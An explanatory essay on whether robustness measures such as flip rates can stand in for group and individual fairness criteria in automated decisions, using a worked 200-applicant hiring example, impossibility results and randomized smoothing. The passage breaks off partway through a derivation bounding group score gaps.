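# Can measures of prediction robustness stand in for measures of fairness?

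## What robustness measures and fairness measures compute

Researchers test machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones, for both robustness and fairness. A robustness measure records how much a model's prediction changes when its input changes. A fairness measure records whether a model treats people, or groups of people, as it should relative to one another. Sometimes both properties require a prediction to stay the same when the input changes. For example, a hiring model's decision shouldn't change because a résumé contains a typo or because the name at the top is a woman's instead of a man's. Because of this overlap, several researchers have proposed using robustness measures to measure fairness. Whether that can work depends on what each measure computes.

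These models typically give each person a score, such as an estimate of how likely an applicant is to do well in a job. Somebody then picks a threshold, and people who score above it get a different decision from everyone else. Lenders use FICO credit scores this way to predict who will repay. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, where a score above the threshold counts against the defendant. Moving the threshold changes who gets accepted, even if the model stays the same.

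A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not improperly depend. Deleting the attribute from the data doesn't prevent this dependence very well, because other features act as proxies that carry information about the attribute. For example, a postcode can reveal a good deal about race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features "redundant encodings" and dismiss deleting the attribute, or "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because of them.

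### Noise, attacks and new settings

Researchers use "robustness" in several ways. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define it broadly enough to cover most of them. A target is robust if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, under a stated range of changes to something else. For a hiring model, the target might be the accept-or-reject decision, and the thing that changes might be the text of the résumé. The range might be one misspelt word per page, and the tolerance might be zero. Calling a model robust doesn't mean much without these details. A defined change to an input, like the misspelling, is called a perturbation.

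The mildest test uses small random changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built such tests for image classifiers, with 15 kinds of damage (fog, motion blur, JPEG compression and so on) at five levels of severity. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x, and y for the right answer. They define two quantities:

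Corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Perturbation robustness = average over perturbations e of P( f(e(x)) = f(x) )

Corruption robustness is accuracy on damaged inputs. Perturbation robustness compares the model's prediction with its own earlier prediction, without using the correct label, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would get a perfect score.

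Random noise rarely happens to land on a model's weakest spot, whereas an attacker goes looking for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this worst case into a formula. They fix a set S of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than some small radius, and look for the model settings θ that minimise

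E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, the attacker picks the change δ that does the most damage, and the engineer then tries to make the average of that damage small. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but on small colour photographs the figure was only 46%. Low worst-case loss guarantees low loss under random changes drawn from the same set, since the attacker could have chosen any of those too. The guarantee doesn't run in the other direction.

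A model can also fail without anyone tampering with its inputs, because the population has changed. This is called *distribution shift*. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the standard case, in which engineers train a model in one environment and deploy it in another. The two environments may differ in their mix of inputs (covariate shift) or in how often each outcome occurs (label shift). Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, then couldn't grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Robustness here means that performance holds up across the change. One strict version is risk invariance, from Makar and D'Amour's *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (2022). A model is risk-invariant if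 its expected loss stays the same across a stated family of data distributions.

### Flip rate

For yes-or-no decisions there is a very simple measure of stability. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when a tester applies a given perturbation:

Flip rate = (number of inputs where f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / (number of inputs)

where x′ is the perturbed version of x. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports some typical values. With heavy typos, affecting 20% of characters, a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its decisions, and a model with 9 billion parameters changed 6.0%.

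The terminology also varies between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the share above the "flip probability", and reserve "flip rate" for that share divided by the same figure for AlexNet, an older network. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), only a change from a right answer to a wrong one counts as a flip. Flip rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Under the plain definition, a flip is not necessarily a mistake. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, describe the flip rate as measuring "output instability independent of correctness". They inserted false health claims into 300 medical and public health questions. Two of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers, which is nearly 60 questions. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and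 GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8, a difference of six questions, which is too small to conclude much about which model is better. For both models, the net loss of correct answers (18 and 24) was far smaller than the number of flips, because many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, point out that a hiring system can be very stable while making consistently poor decisions. They invented 102 candidates across 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in several styles, with the same facts. Each system scored the résumés individually, and the researchers then compared the scores in pairs. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the language models at judging candidates, giving the stronger one a higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but it changed 29.6% of its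 pairwise decisions when only the presentation changed. BM25, a keyword-matching formula, changed only 4.0% of its decisions but scored the stronger candidate higher in just 48.8% of pairs. The test somewhat favored BM25 on stability, since the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases it matches.

### Three group criteria and 200 applicants

Fairness measures need more information than this. The most common ones compare groups, and they are easiest to follow with a concrete pool of applicants. Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 people from Group B apply for jobs, and a model accepts some of them:

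| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, which is 60% for Group A and 30% for Group B. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and D = 1 means the model accepts them.

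**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The model fails demographic parity because it selects 56% of one group and 38% of the other. The ratio of those rates is 68%, which also falls short of the "80% rule" in the American legal literature. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity as a definition of fairness. An employer could satisfy it by carefully choosing qualified people from one group and accepting unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. A perfect model would also fail it, since accepting exactly the 90 qualified people in this pool would mean selection rates of 60% and 30%.

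**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model passes because, in every group, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of getting in and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance.

**Calibration across groups** requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. If S is the score, then for every value s:

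P(Y = 1 | G = A, S = s) = P(Y = 1 | G = B, S = s)

For yes-or-no predictions, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) replaces the score with the decision, so the measure requires accepted people in both groups to be equally likely to be qualified. The predictions fail this requirement because 86% of accepted people in Group A are qualified, compared with 63% in Group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this version predictive parity and distinguishes it from calibration of the score, because a well-calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold.

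### Why the criteria conflict

A better model could not satisfy all three criteria. Suppose the employer wants 86% of the people accepted from Group B to be qualified, as in Group A. If the model still accepts 24 qualified people from Group B, it can accept only 4 unqualified ones instead of 14. The false positive rate in Group B then drops to 6%, while in Group A it is still 20%, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. Or suppose the employer wants equal selection rates and accepts 56 people from each group. Group B has only 30 qualified applicants, so at least 26 of the 56 must be unqualified, and the false positive rate there rises to at least 37%.

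Chouldechova gives the equation behind this. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate (the share of qualified people whom the model rejects), and PPV the share of accepted people who are qualified. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This formula follows from counting the accepted people in two ways, and it holds for any model. It gives 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group A and 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group B. If two groups have different values of p and the same PPV, their FPR and FNR can't both match unless the model accepts no unqualified people.

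Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, where a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score are qualified. They also ask that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too, which is a version of equalized odds for scores. The core of the proof is short enough to run on the 200 applicants. Let q be the average score of qualified people and u the average score of unqualified people. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

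Group A: 60q + 40u = 60

Group B: 30q + 70u = 30

The only solution is q = 1 and u = 0, which is a perfect predictor. If both groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could satisfy them. The fairness conditions can all hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting them all approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human decision-makers.

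Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, also fails when two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, unless the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a lottery would. This is because a group's selection rate is its true positive rate times p, plus its false positive rate times (1 − p), where p is its base rate, the share of its members who are qualified.

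This arithmetic was central to the best-known dispute over fairness in prediction. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data, from Broward County in Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when base rates differ this much, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups. This analysis treats the recorded outcomes as accurate. Anthis and Veitch consider the possibility that race affects which crimes the police report and prosecute, in which case part of the gap in base rates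 would come from the records rather than from behaviour. Hiring models have the same weakness, because recording someone as "qualified" usually depends on a person's judgement.

Other definitions of fairness compare individuals. Individual fairness requires that similar people, as defined by a similarity metric, receive similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group and everything caused by group membership had changed accordingly.

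### One typo, 200 applications

Suppose an auditor adds a typo to each of the 200 applications and runs the model again. Ten decisions change, so the flip rate is 5%. The auditor calculates this rate by comparing the two lists of decisions, without using the applicants' groups or qualifications. The rate would still be 5% if all ten were qualified applicants from Group B whom the model accepted before the typo and rejected after it.

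A flip rate appeals to people who want to measure fairness because it can be computed without knowing each person's group or whether they were really qualified. Checking equalized odds or calibration requires both, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. The idea also has some conceptual support. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, defines a robust behaviour as one that a model keeps up on all "relevantly similar" inputs, and notes that for automated decisions these could be inputs that differ only in attributes like gender or disability status. A robustness test that changes only those attributes is much like a test for discrimination, but this similarity doesn't settle whether a count of changed decisions can replace a comparison of how a model treats different groups.

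## Why neither robustness nor group fairness implies the other

Some researchers define robustness and fairness in almost the same form. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, treat both as conditions on pairs of inputs. If two inputs x and x′ are related in a certain way, the model must put them in the same class:

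related(x, x′) → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

For robustness, x and x′ are related if no feature differs by more than a small tolerance. For fairness, they are related if a protected attribute differs and every other feature is the same or nearly the same. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly defines a model as fair if its decision stays the same when gender, race or age changes along with small changes to everything else.

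A model can still have one property without the other. Athavale and colleagues trained small networks on public datasets and checked them with a verifier, a program that either proves a property for all possible inputs or finds a counterexample. Their network for German credit data, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, passed the fairness test. Changing the recorded gender or age never flipped a decision made with more than 50% confidence, which with two classes is practically every decision. But small changes to the features flipped some decisions, though none above about 75% confidence. The network for COMPAS data was robust for all decisions above 50% confidence, but changing the recorded gender could flip a decision at any level of confidence.

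That kind of fairness only concerns the recorded attribute. Group criteria such as demographic parity don't fit the template, because no pair of people can violate them. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish individual from group fairness. A rejected applicant can show individual unfairness by pointing to one friend who got in with lower grades. No fixed number of cases can prove that two groups have unequal selection rates, because adding more people could make the rates equal.

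| | Flip rate | Group fairness criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The contents of one application | The applicant, and so the group |
| What the measure compares | A decision with the decision on an altered copy | Rates in one group with rates in another |
| Data needed | A working copy of the model and some inputs | Decisions and groups, plus true outcomes for equalized odds and calibration |
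| Value judgement | Which changes shouldn't matter | Which groups to compare, and which rates should match |

Measuring group fairness and measuring robustness require largely different data. Hardt and colleagues call group criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, this distribution is a table of eight numbers. An outsider could fill in the table from a company's hiring records without seeing the model. They couldn't calculate a flip rate, because the records don't include what the model would have done with a misspelt application.

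Ben-David and colleagues also require any fairness notion to rate two rules equally if they agree about every real person in the population. A flip rate does not meet this requirement. Suppose two models make the same decisions on 200 real applications, but adding a typo to each application changes ten of the first model's decisions and none of the second's. Their flip rates are 5% and 0%, even though they treat every real applicant the same.

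*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) draws the same contrast in formal logic. It defines robustness as a model keeping its performance on every dataset close to the test set, and group fairness as two groups within a single dataset getting indistinguishable results. Kawamoto's example is a car that detects pedestrians. A robust detector might still find 90% of them when the images are noisy. If half the pedestrians are women, the detector could reach that 90% by finding 95% of the men and 85% of the women.

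### An address rule and a hash rule

Two hiring rules are enough to prove that neither robustness nor group fairness implies the other. Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for jobs, and half of each group is qualified, wherever they live. In Group A, 80 people live in the north of the city, compared with 20 in Group B.

The address rule accepts everyone from the north and nobody else. The hash rule runs each application through a hash function, which turns a text into a number, and accepts the applicant if the number is even. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. The table also includes a rule that accepts everyone.

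| | Address rule | Hash rule | Accept everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped by a typo outside the address field | 0% | about 50% | 0% |
| Selection rate, A and B | 80%, 20% | about 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 20% | about 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 80%, 20% | about 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified, A and B | 50%, 50% | about 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

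The address rule is perfectly robust to typos but badly fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. Flipping the applicant's group attribute wouldn't reveal these failures either, because the rule doesn't use it. The rule resembles redlining, in which lenders avoid certain neighbourhoods. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists redlining among the discriminatory practices that a definition of fairness should rule out. The rule does pass predictive parity, because living in the north is unrelated to being qualified and accepted people in both groups are equally likely to be qualified.

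The hash rule is about as fragile as a rule can be, yet it approximately satisfies all three group criteria. Chance alone would typically produce a gap between the selection rates of around seven percentage points with 100 people per group, and usually under one point with 10,000.

Both rules are useless for finding good employees, but more accurate rules can also be robust without being fair, or fair without being robust. Suppose the employer has a reliable test of who is qualified, and typos don't affect its results. A rule that accepts qualified people from the north is correct for about 75% of applicants, and no typo flips its decisions, but it accepts 80% of the qualified people in Group A and only 20% in Group B. A second rule accepts qualified people unless their hash is divisible by four. It is correct for about 87.5% of applicants and accepts roughly three quarters of the qualified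 people in each group, but a single typo in every application would flip about 19% of its decisions.

Researchers have also found that improving fairness can make real models less robust. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports this for image classifiers under attack, and traces it to the distance between the inputs and the decision boundary, where a model's answer changes. The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the change needed to push it across. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) calls trade-offs between fairness and robustness "inevitable", because methods for improving fairness usually have a large effect on a model's performance. This is too strong as a general claim, since a model that accepts everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds with a flip rate of zero, but it is more plausible as a description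 of what those methods tend to do.

### Accepting everyone, and making no mistakes

A constant rule, which gives every applicant the same decision, always does well on these measures. Athavale and colleagues point out that only "degenerate" networks, which give every input the same label, can satisfy a strict robustness condition that makes no exception for low-confidence decisions. If the features vary continuously, a tester can turn any accepted application into any rejected one through a series of tiny steps. The decision must flip at one of those steps, and the inputs on either side of it violate the condition.

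Whether a constant rule is fair is disputed. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. The system treats everyone the same, but Fleisher argues that applicants who could have succeeded can rightly complain of unfairness, because nobody could justify the decision to them. For Ben-David and colleagues, fairness always involves comparing people, so a bad decision that falls on everyone alike would be mistaken but not unfair. On either view, an employer can't show that its hiring is acceptable by citing a flip rate of zero and equal rates across groups, because a system that rejects everyone would have both.

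A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Its flip rate could be anything, because it could classify every application correctly as submitted and still change its decisions when typos are added. The conflict between fairness and accuracy can be worse when people with identical features can have different outcomes. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for some such data, no predictor can have equal true positive rates across groups and also be more accurate than a constant rule.

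### The argument that a robustness score measures fairness

The case for using a robustness score as a fairness score can be set out in three steps:

1. A decision is unfair if it depends on irrelevant features.
2. A perturbation test detects whether a decision depends on the features it changes.
3. So a perturbation test detects unfairness, and a model that passes is fair.

The first premise has a respectable history. Dwork and colleagues quote the economist Calsamiglia, who writes that philosophers define equality of opportunity as requiring that a person's well-being not depend on irrelevant characteristics. Researchers have also used versions of the argument. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, propose measuring fairness by how strongly a prediction responds to the protected attribute. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness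 and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) treats the robustness of a person's prediction as that person's fairness score. It suggests using a standard model for people with high scores and a fairness-constrained model, which may be less accurate, for the rest.

However, the first premise covers both too much and too little. A typo is irrelevant to whether someone can do a job, so the premise makes every flip caused by a typo unfair. It might be reasonable to tell the person who lost the job that the flip was unfair, but it isn't discrimination between groups, and the hash rule does it to everyone equally. The premise also misses Fleisher's college that rejects everyone, because its decisions don't depend on any feature.

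Sometimes a fair decision has to depend on group membership. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the majority steers its most talented towards finance. An organisation that wants the best people but ignores group membership might pick finance students from both groups and overlook the best minority candidates. Fleisher describes a university that adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. A black applicant with 1250 might then count as similar to a white applicant with 1400. This policy would fail a fairness test that requires the decision to stay the same when only the recorded race changes. A supporter of the policy could reply that race is relevant here, but a perturbation test couldn't establish that.

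The second premise is true, within limits. A flip shows that the decision depends on whatever the tester changed, but the absence of a flip shows less, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold. In another of Fleisher's examples, two nearly identical applicants get admission scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and the main difference between them is that the second comes from a less wealthy family. If the college admits everyone above 0.6, both get in and the flip rate is zero. The decision would flip only if the threshold were between the two scores.

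Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the first premise concerns all irrelevant features and the second concerns only those the tester changed. An unfair model will pass the test if it relies on an irrelevant feature that the tester left alone, as the address rule does. Maughan and Near acknowledge that a model could have low sensitivity to the protected attribute on their own measure and still make unfair predictions by relying on features that correlate with it. If the proposal to sort people by fairness score used attribute flips and were applied to the address rule, all 200 applicants would get a perfect score and none would go to the fairness-constrained model.

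### Adding proxies to the test

A defender of the argument could reply that the tester should change the address as well. If the tester switches every applicant's address between north and south, all 200 decisions flip, which is the worst possible result for the address rule. In general, the tester could perturb every proxy along with the protected attribute.

This catches the address rule, but somebody has to decide which features to test. Suppose the job is driving a forklift, and 80 people in Group A and 20 in Group B hold the licence that the law requires. A rule that accepts licence holders has the same selection rates as the address rule, and swapping everyone's licence status flips all 200 decisions, so the two rules get identical results on this test. Most people would say that an employer may consider the licence but not the address, although some would want to know why so few people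 in Group B could get a licence. The flip rates can't show which features an employer may consider, because the tester has to decide that before choosing what to perturb.

Perturbing every feature that correlates with group membership doesn't avoid the choice of which features to perturb. Education, work experience and test scores often correlate with group membership to some degree, and a rule unaffected by changes to any of them would give nearly everyone the same prediction.

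Fleisher makes the same objection to individual fairness, which depends on a similarity metric. Choosing a set of perturbations amounts to choosing a simple metric, because it means treating an application and its altered copies as alike. Fleisher compares the university that adds points to black applicants' scores with another whose system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The second system predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. Both systems take race into account, and each would satisfy individual fairness under some similarity metric. Distinguishing them requires a moral judgement about which use of race is fair. Philosophers have long objected that the principle of treating like cases alike gives no guidance until someone says what makes two cases alike.

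Several researchers accept that the judgement has to come from somewhere else. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator might impose the similarity metric, or that a civil rights organisation might propose one. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) suggests building it by asking a "human fairness arbiter" who is similar to whom. Fleisher worries that such arbiters may share unconscious biases, in which case consulting more of them wouldn't help. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the metric itself seems to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem. A suitable metric is rarely available in practice, according to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), and auditors often compare each person with their nearest neighbours in the data instead. This assumes that people with similar records deserve similar treatment, which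 is also a moral judgement.

Once people have made these decisions, a perturbation test can still help check whether a model meets the standard they chose. If everyone agrees that an employer shouldn't consider addresses, swapping addresses is a good way to find out whether a model uses them.

Another possible repair is to compare robustness between groups. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where small changes to the input can alter a model's predictions more easily for one part of the population than for another. This is a form of unequal treatment that an overall flip rate would hide. But measuring it requires knowing who belongs to which group, and one of the main advantages of a flip rate is that it doesn't need that information. Comparing groups this way also wouldn't have caught the address rule, under which typos flip 0% of decisions in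 both groups.

### One score and several criteria

If "fairness" means the group criteria, a single robustness score also can't track them all, because they can rank the same models differently. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all at once.

For example, the earlier hiring model, with selection rates of 56% and 38%, satisfied equalized odds but not demographic parity. Accepting 56 people from each group instead would satisfy demographic parity but violate equalized odds. A robustness score that ranks either version above the other will conflict with one of the two criteria.

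Someone who wants to use robustness as a stand-in for fairness could claim only that a robustness score tracks one particular fairness criterion under stated conditions. This narrower claim is much better because researchers can prove or refute it. For example, Makar and D'Amour prove that a strict form of equalized odds implies risk invariance, given certain assumptions about how the data arise. They also show that demographic parity conflicts with risk invariance in the same setting.

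## Individual fairness and the smoothness condition it shares with robustness

Of all the fairness criteria, individual fairness looks most like a robustness guarantee. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced it, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They turn the principle into an inequality that must hold for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

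Here d is the similarity metric. It is near 0 for people who are alike for the purposes of the decision and near 1 for people who are very different. M(x) is the model's output for person x, given as probabilities, and D is the distance between two outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Fleisher's two college applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, who differed mainly in family wealth, might be 0.01 apart on a metric that ignores wealth. The condition would then allow their scores to differ by at most 0.01, so the difference of 0.2 violates it.

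Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Its general form is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

and the smallest L that works for every pair is the model's Lipschitz constant. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1, but this is only a choice of units. A score that rises by 0.05 for each year of work experience has a constant of 0.05 if distance is in years, and a constant of 1 if distance is in units of 20 years. Having a finite constant is also no achievement, since every model has one on a finite dataset of distinct people, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out. The constant only means something alongside a metric that people have reason to accept.

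Robustness researchers use the same inequality, with d measuring how much an input has changed. *fAux* (2022) describes the two criteria as "nearly identical" in form but notes that testers use them for different purposes. Robustness testers look for unusual or adversarial inputs that make the model fail, while fairness testers examine how the model responds to protected attributes.

The metrics also need different justifications. An engineer testing an image classifier can measure distance by how much each pixel changes, because a poor choice of pixel distance wrongs nobody. Choosing d for job applicants means deciding which differences between them should be allowed to affect their chances. This is a moral judgement, so Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision.

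Robustness guarantees usually cover only inputs within a small radius of each other, whereas individual fairness limits how differently a model can treat any two people, with looser limits for people who are less similar. The difference can disappear if every point between two people is also a possible input, because a chain of small steps then connects them and the limits on the steps add up to a limit for the pair. But real populations have gaps, and a condition on near neighbours doesn't restrict how differently a model treats people on opposite sides of a gap. Checking all pairs is harder, though, and according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no method that only samples from the population can guarantee individual fairness for everyone in it.

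Individual fairness doesn't require the true outcomes, unlike adversarial training, which penalises wrong answers. It doesn't require group labels either, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) counts as an advantage where demographic data is missing or private. Once somebody has supplied the similarity metric, checking a pair of people takes about as little computation as checking whether a prediction flips.

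*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) proves that individual fairness, under a metric that accounts for protected attributes and the causal links between features, implies both adversarial robustness and counterfactual fairness. Neither of those properties implies individual fairness under that metric.

### Working backwards from a model to its metric

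Because a good metric is hard to write down, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, start from a finished model instead. They find a metric under which the model is individually fair, then let people judge whether that metric is reasonable. This should be easier than inventing one from scratch.

Any given model satisfies individual fairness under many metrics, because increasing the distances only loosens the condition. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore look for a *minimal* metric. A metric is minimal if the model satisfies individual fairness under it, but not under any other metric in the family being considered whose distances are all as small or smaller.

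If the family includes every possible metric, the answer is simple. The only minimal metric is the one that defines the distance between two people as the difference between their predictions:

d(x, y) = D(h(x), h(y))

where h is the model. The model satisfies the condition exactly, with no slack, so shrinking the distance between any two people who get different predictions would cause a violation.

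So every model is individually fair under some metric. The hash rule, which accepts applicants whose application text hashes to an even number, is individually fair if two people count as identical whenever their hashes are both even or both odd. The address rule is individually fair if two people count as identical whenever they both live in the north of the city or both live in the south. Calling a model "individually fair" without naming the metric is therefore uninformative.

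This minimal metric is just the model written in another form, so it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Yeom and Fredrikson get something more useful by allowing only weighted metrics, which give each feature a fixed weight. For a linear model, h(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ plus a constant, the unique minimal metric of this kind is

d(x, y) = |β₁| × |x₁ − y₁| + … + |βₖ| × |xₖ − yₖ|

The weights are the absolute values of the model's coefficients. The model satisfies the condition because the total change in the score can't exceed the summed sizes of the changes from each feature. No smaller weights would work, because for some pairs of people all the differences change the score in the same direction, and the total change then equals that sum.

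Suppose a hiring score adds 0.04 for each year of experience and 0.12 for living in the north. Under the minimal metric, two applicants who live on opposite sides of the city are as far apart as two whose experience differs by three years. A manager or a court can discuss whether that is acceptable without understanding the rest of the math. But the distances are only upper limits on the difference in scores. A northerner with five years of experience and a southerner with eight have the same score, but they are 0.24 apart under the metric.

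Yeom and Fredrikson suggest that if the distance between two people is zero whenever they differ only in race, the model doesn't use race directly to discriminate. It could still discriminate indirectly, because the address rule meets this test too.

### Enforcing a metric with random noise

Neural networks have no short list of coefficients to inspect, so for them Yeom and Fredrikson choose a metric and force the model to satisfy it. They use randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers had used to defend models against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to change the answer. It has three steps:

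1. Add random noise to a person's features.
2. Run the original model on the noisy record and note its answer.
3. Repeat this many times, and output the share of runs that gave each answer.

For example, suppose a model accepts everyone with at least ten years of experience. It rejects an applicant with 9.5 years and accepts one with 10.5. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years, the smoothed model gives these applicants scores of about 0.475 and 0.525. Their noisy copies mostly cover the same range, so the original model gives a similar mix of answers for both. This works whatever the original model is. For one feature, the limit is

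|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ |x − y| / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 × |x − y| / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ at eight years, the score can change by at most about 0.05 per year of experience. When there are several features, those with smaller weights in the metric get more noise, so that they have less influence on the score.

Engineers who use smoothing to defend against attackers normally calculate a separate safe radius for each input, and this radius can be very small near the decision boundary. Yeom and Fredrikson instead prove a single limit that holds for every input, as individual fairness requires.

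The guarantee covers only the probabilities, so an employer who wants to keep it has to hold a lottery, in which the applicant with a score of 0.525 gets the job 52.5% of the time. If the employer accepts everyone above 0.5 instead, the applicants with 9.5 and 10.5 years get opposite decisions again. Needing a lottery is a drawback of individual fairness, because a lottery can give different decisions to two people with identical records. Fleisher mentions a related objection from the philosophy of law, that treating like cases alike in this strict sense would forbid sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age.

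Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothing on datasets about income, reoffending, involvement in shootings and epileptic seizures. They set each metric's weights in proportion to the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simpler model, trained on the same data. On the seizure data, the neural network was 96.6% accurate before smoothing and the logistic regression was 82.2% accurate. Smoothing with Gaussian noise lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three types of metric tested. On the other datasets, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5 points of the logistic regression's, so there was little extra accuracy for smoothing to preserve.

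These results are less encouraging for fairness than they look. Measuring accuracy means picking the more likely answer, and Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee. The best result comes from classifying one-second brain recordings, where discrimination isn't the main worry. The metric's weights come from a logistic regression, so they reflect which features predict the recorded outcome, not which ones an institution may fairly use. If heavier policing makes some feature a good predictor of recorded reoffending, that feature gets a large weight, and the metric allows it to make a large difference to people's scores.

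### How unequal a smooth model can be

Limiting the differences between individuals also limits the gap between groups, by an amount that depends on how far apart the groups are. Suppose Groups A and B have the same number of members, and pair each person aᵢ in Group A with a person bᵢ in Group B. The gap between the groups' mean scores is the average gap within the pairs, so

|mean score of A − mean score of B| ≤ average of |f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)| ≤ L × average of d(aᵢ, bᵢ)

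This is true for any way of pairing people up, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. That smallest average is called the *earth mover's distance* between the groups, W(A, B), after the work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Therefore

|mean score of A − mean score of B| ≤ L × W(A, B)

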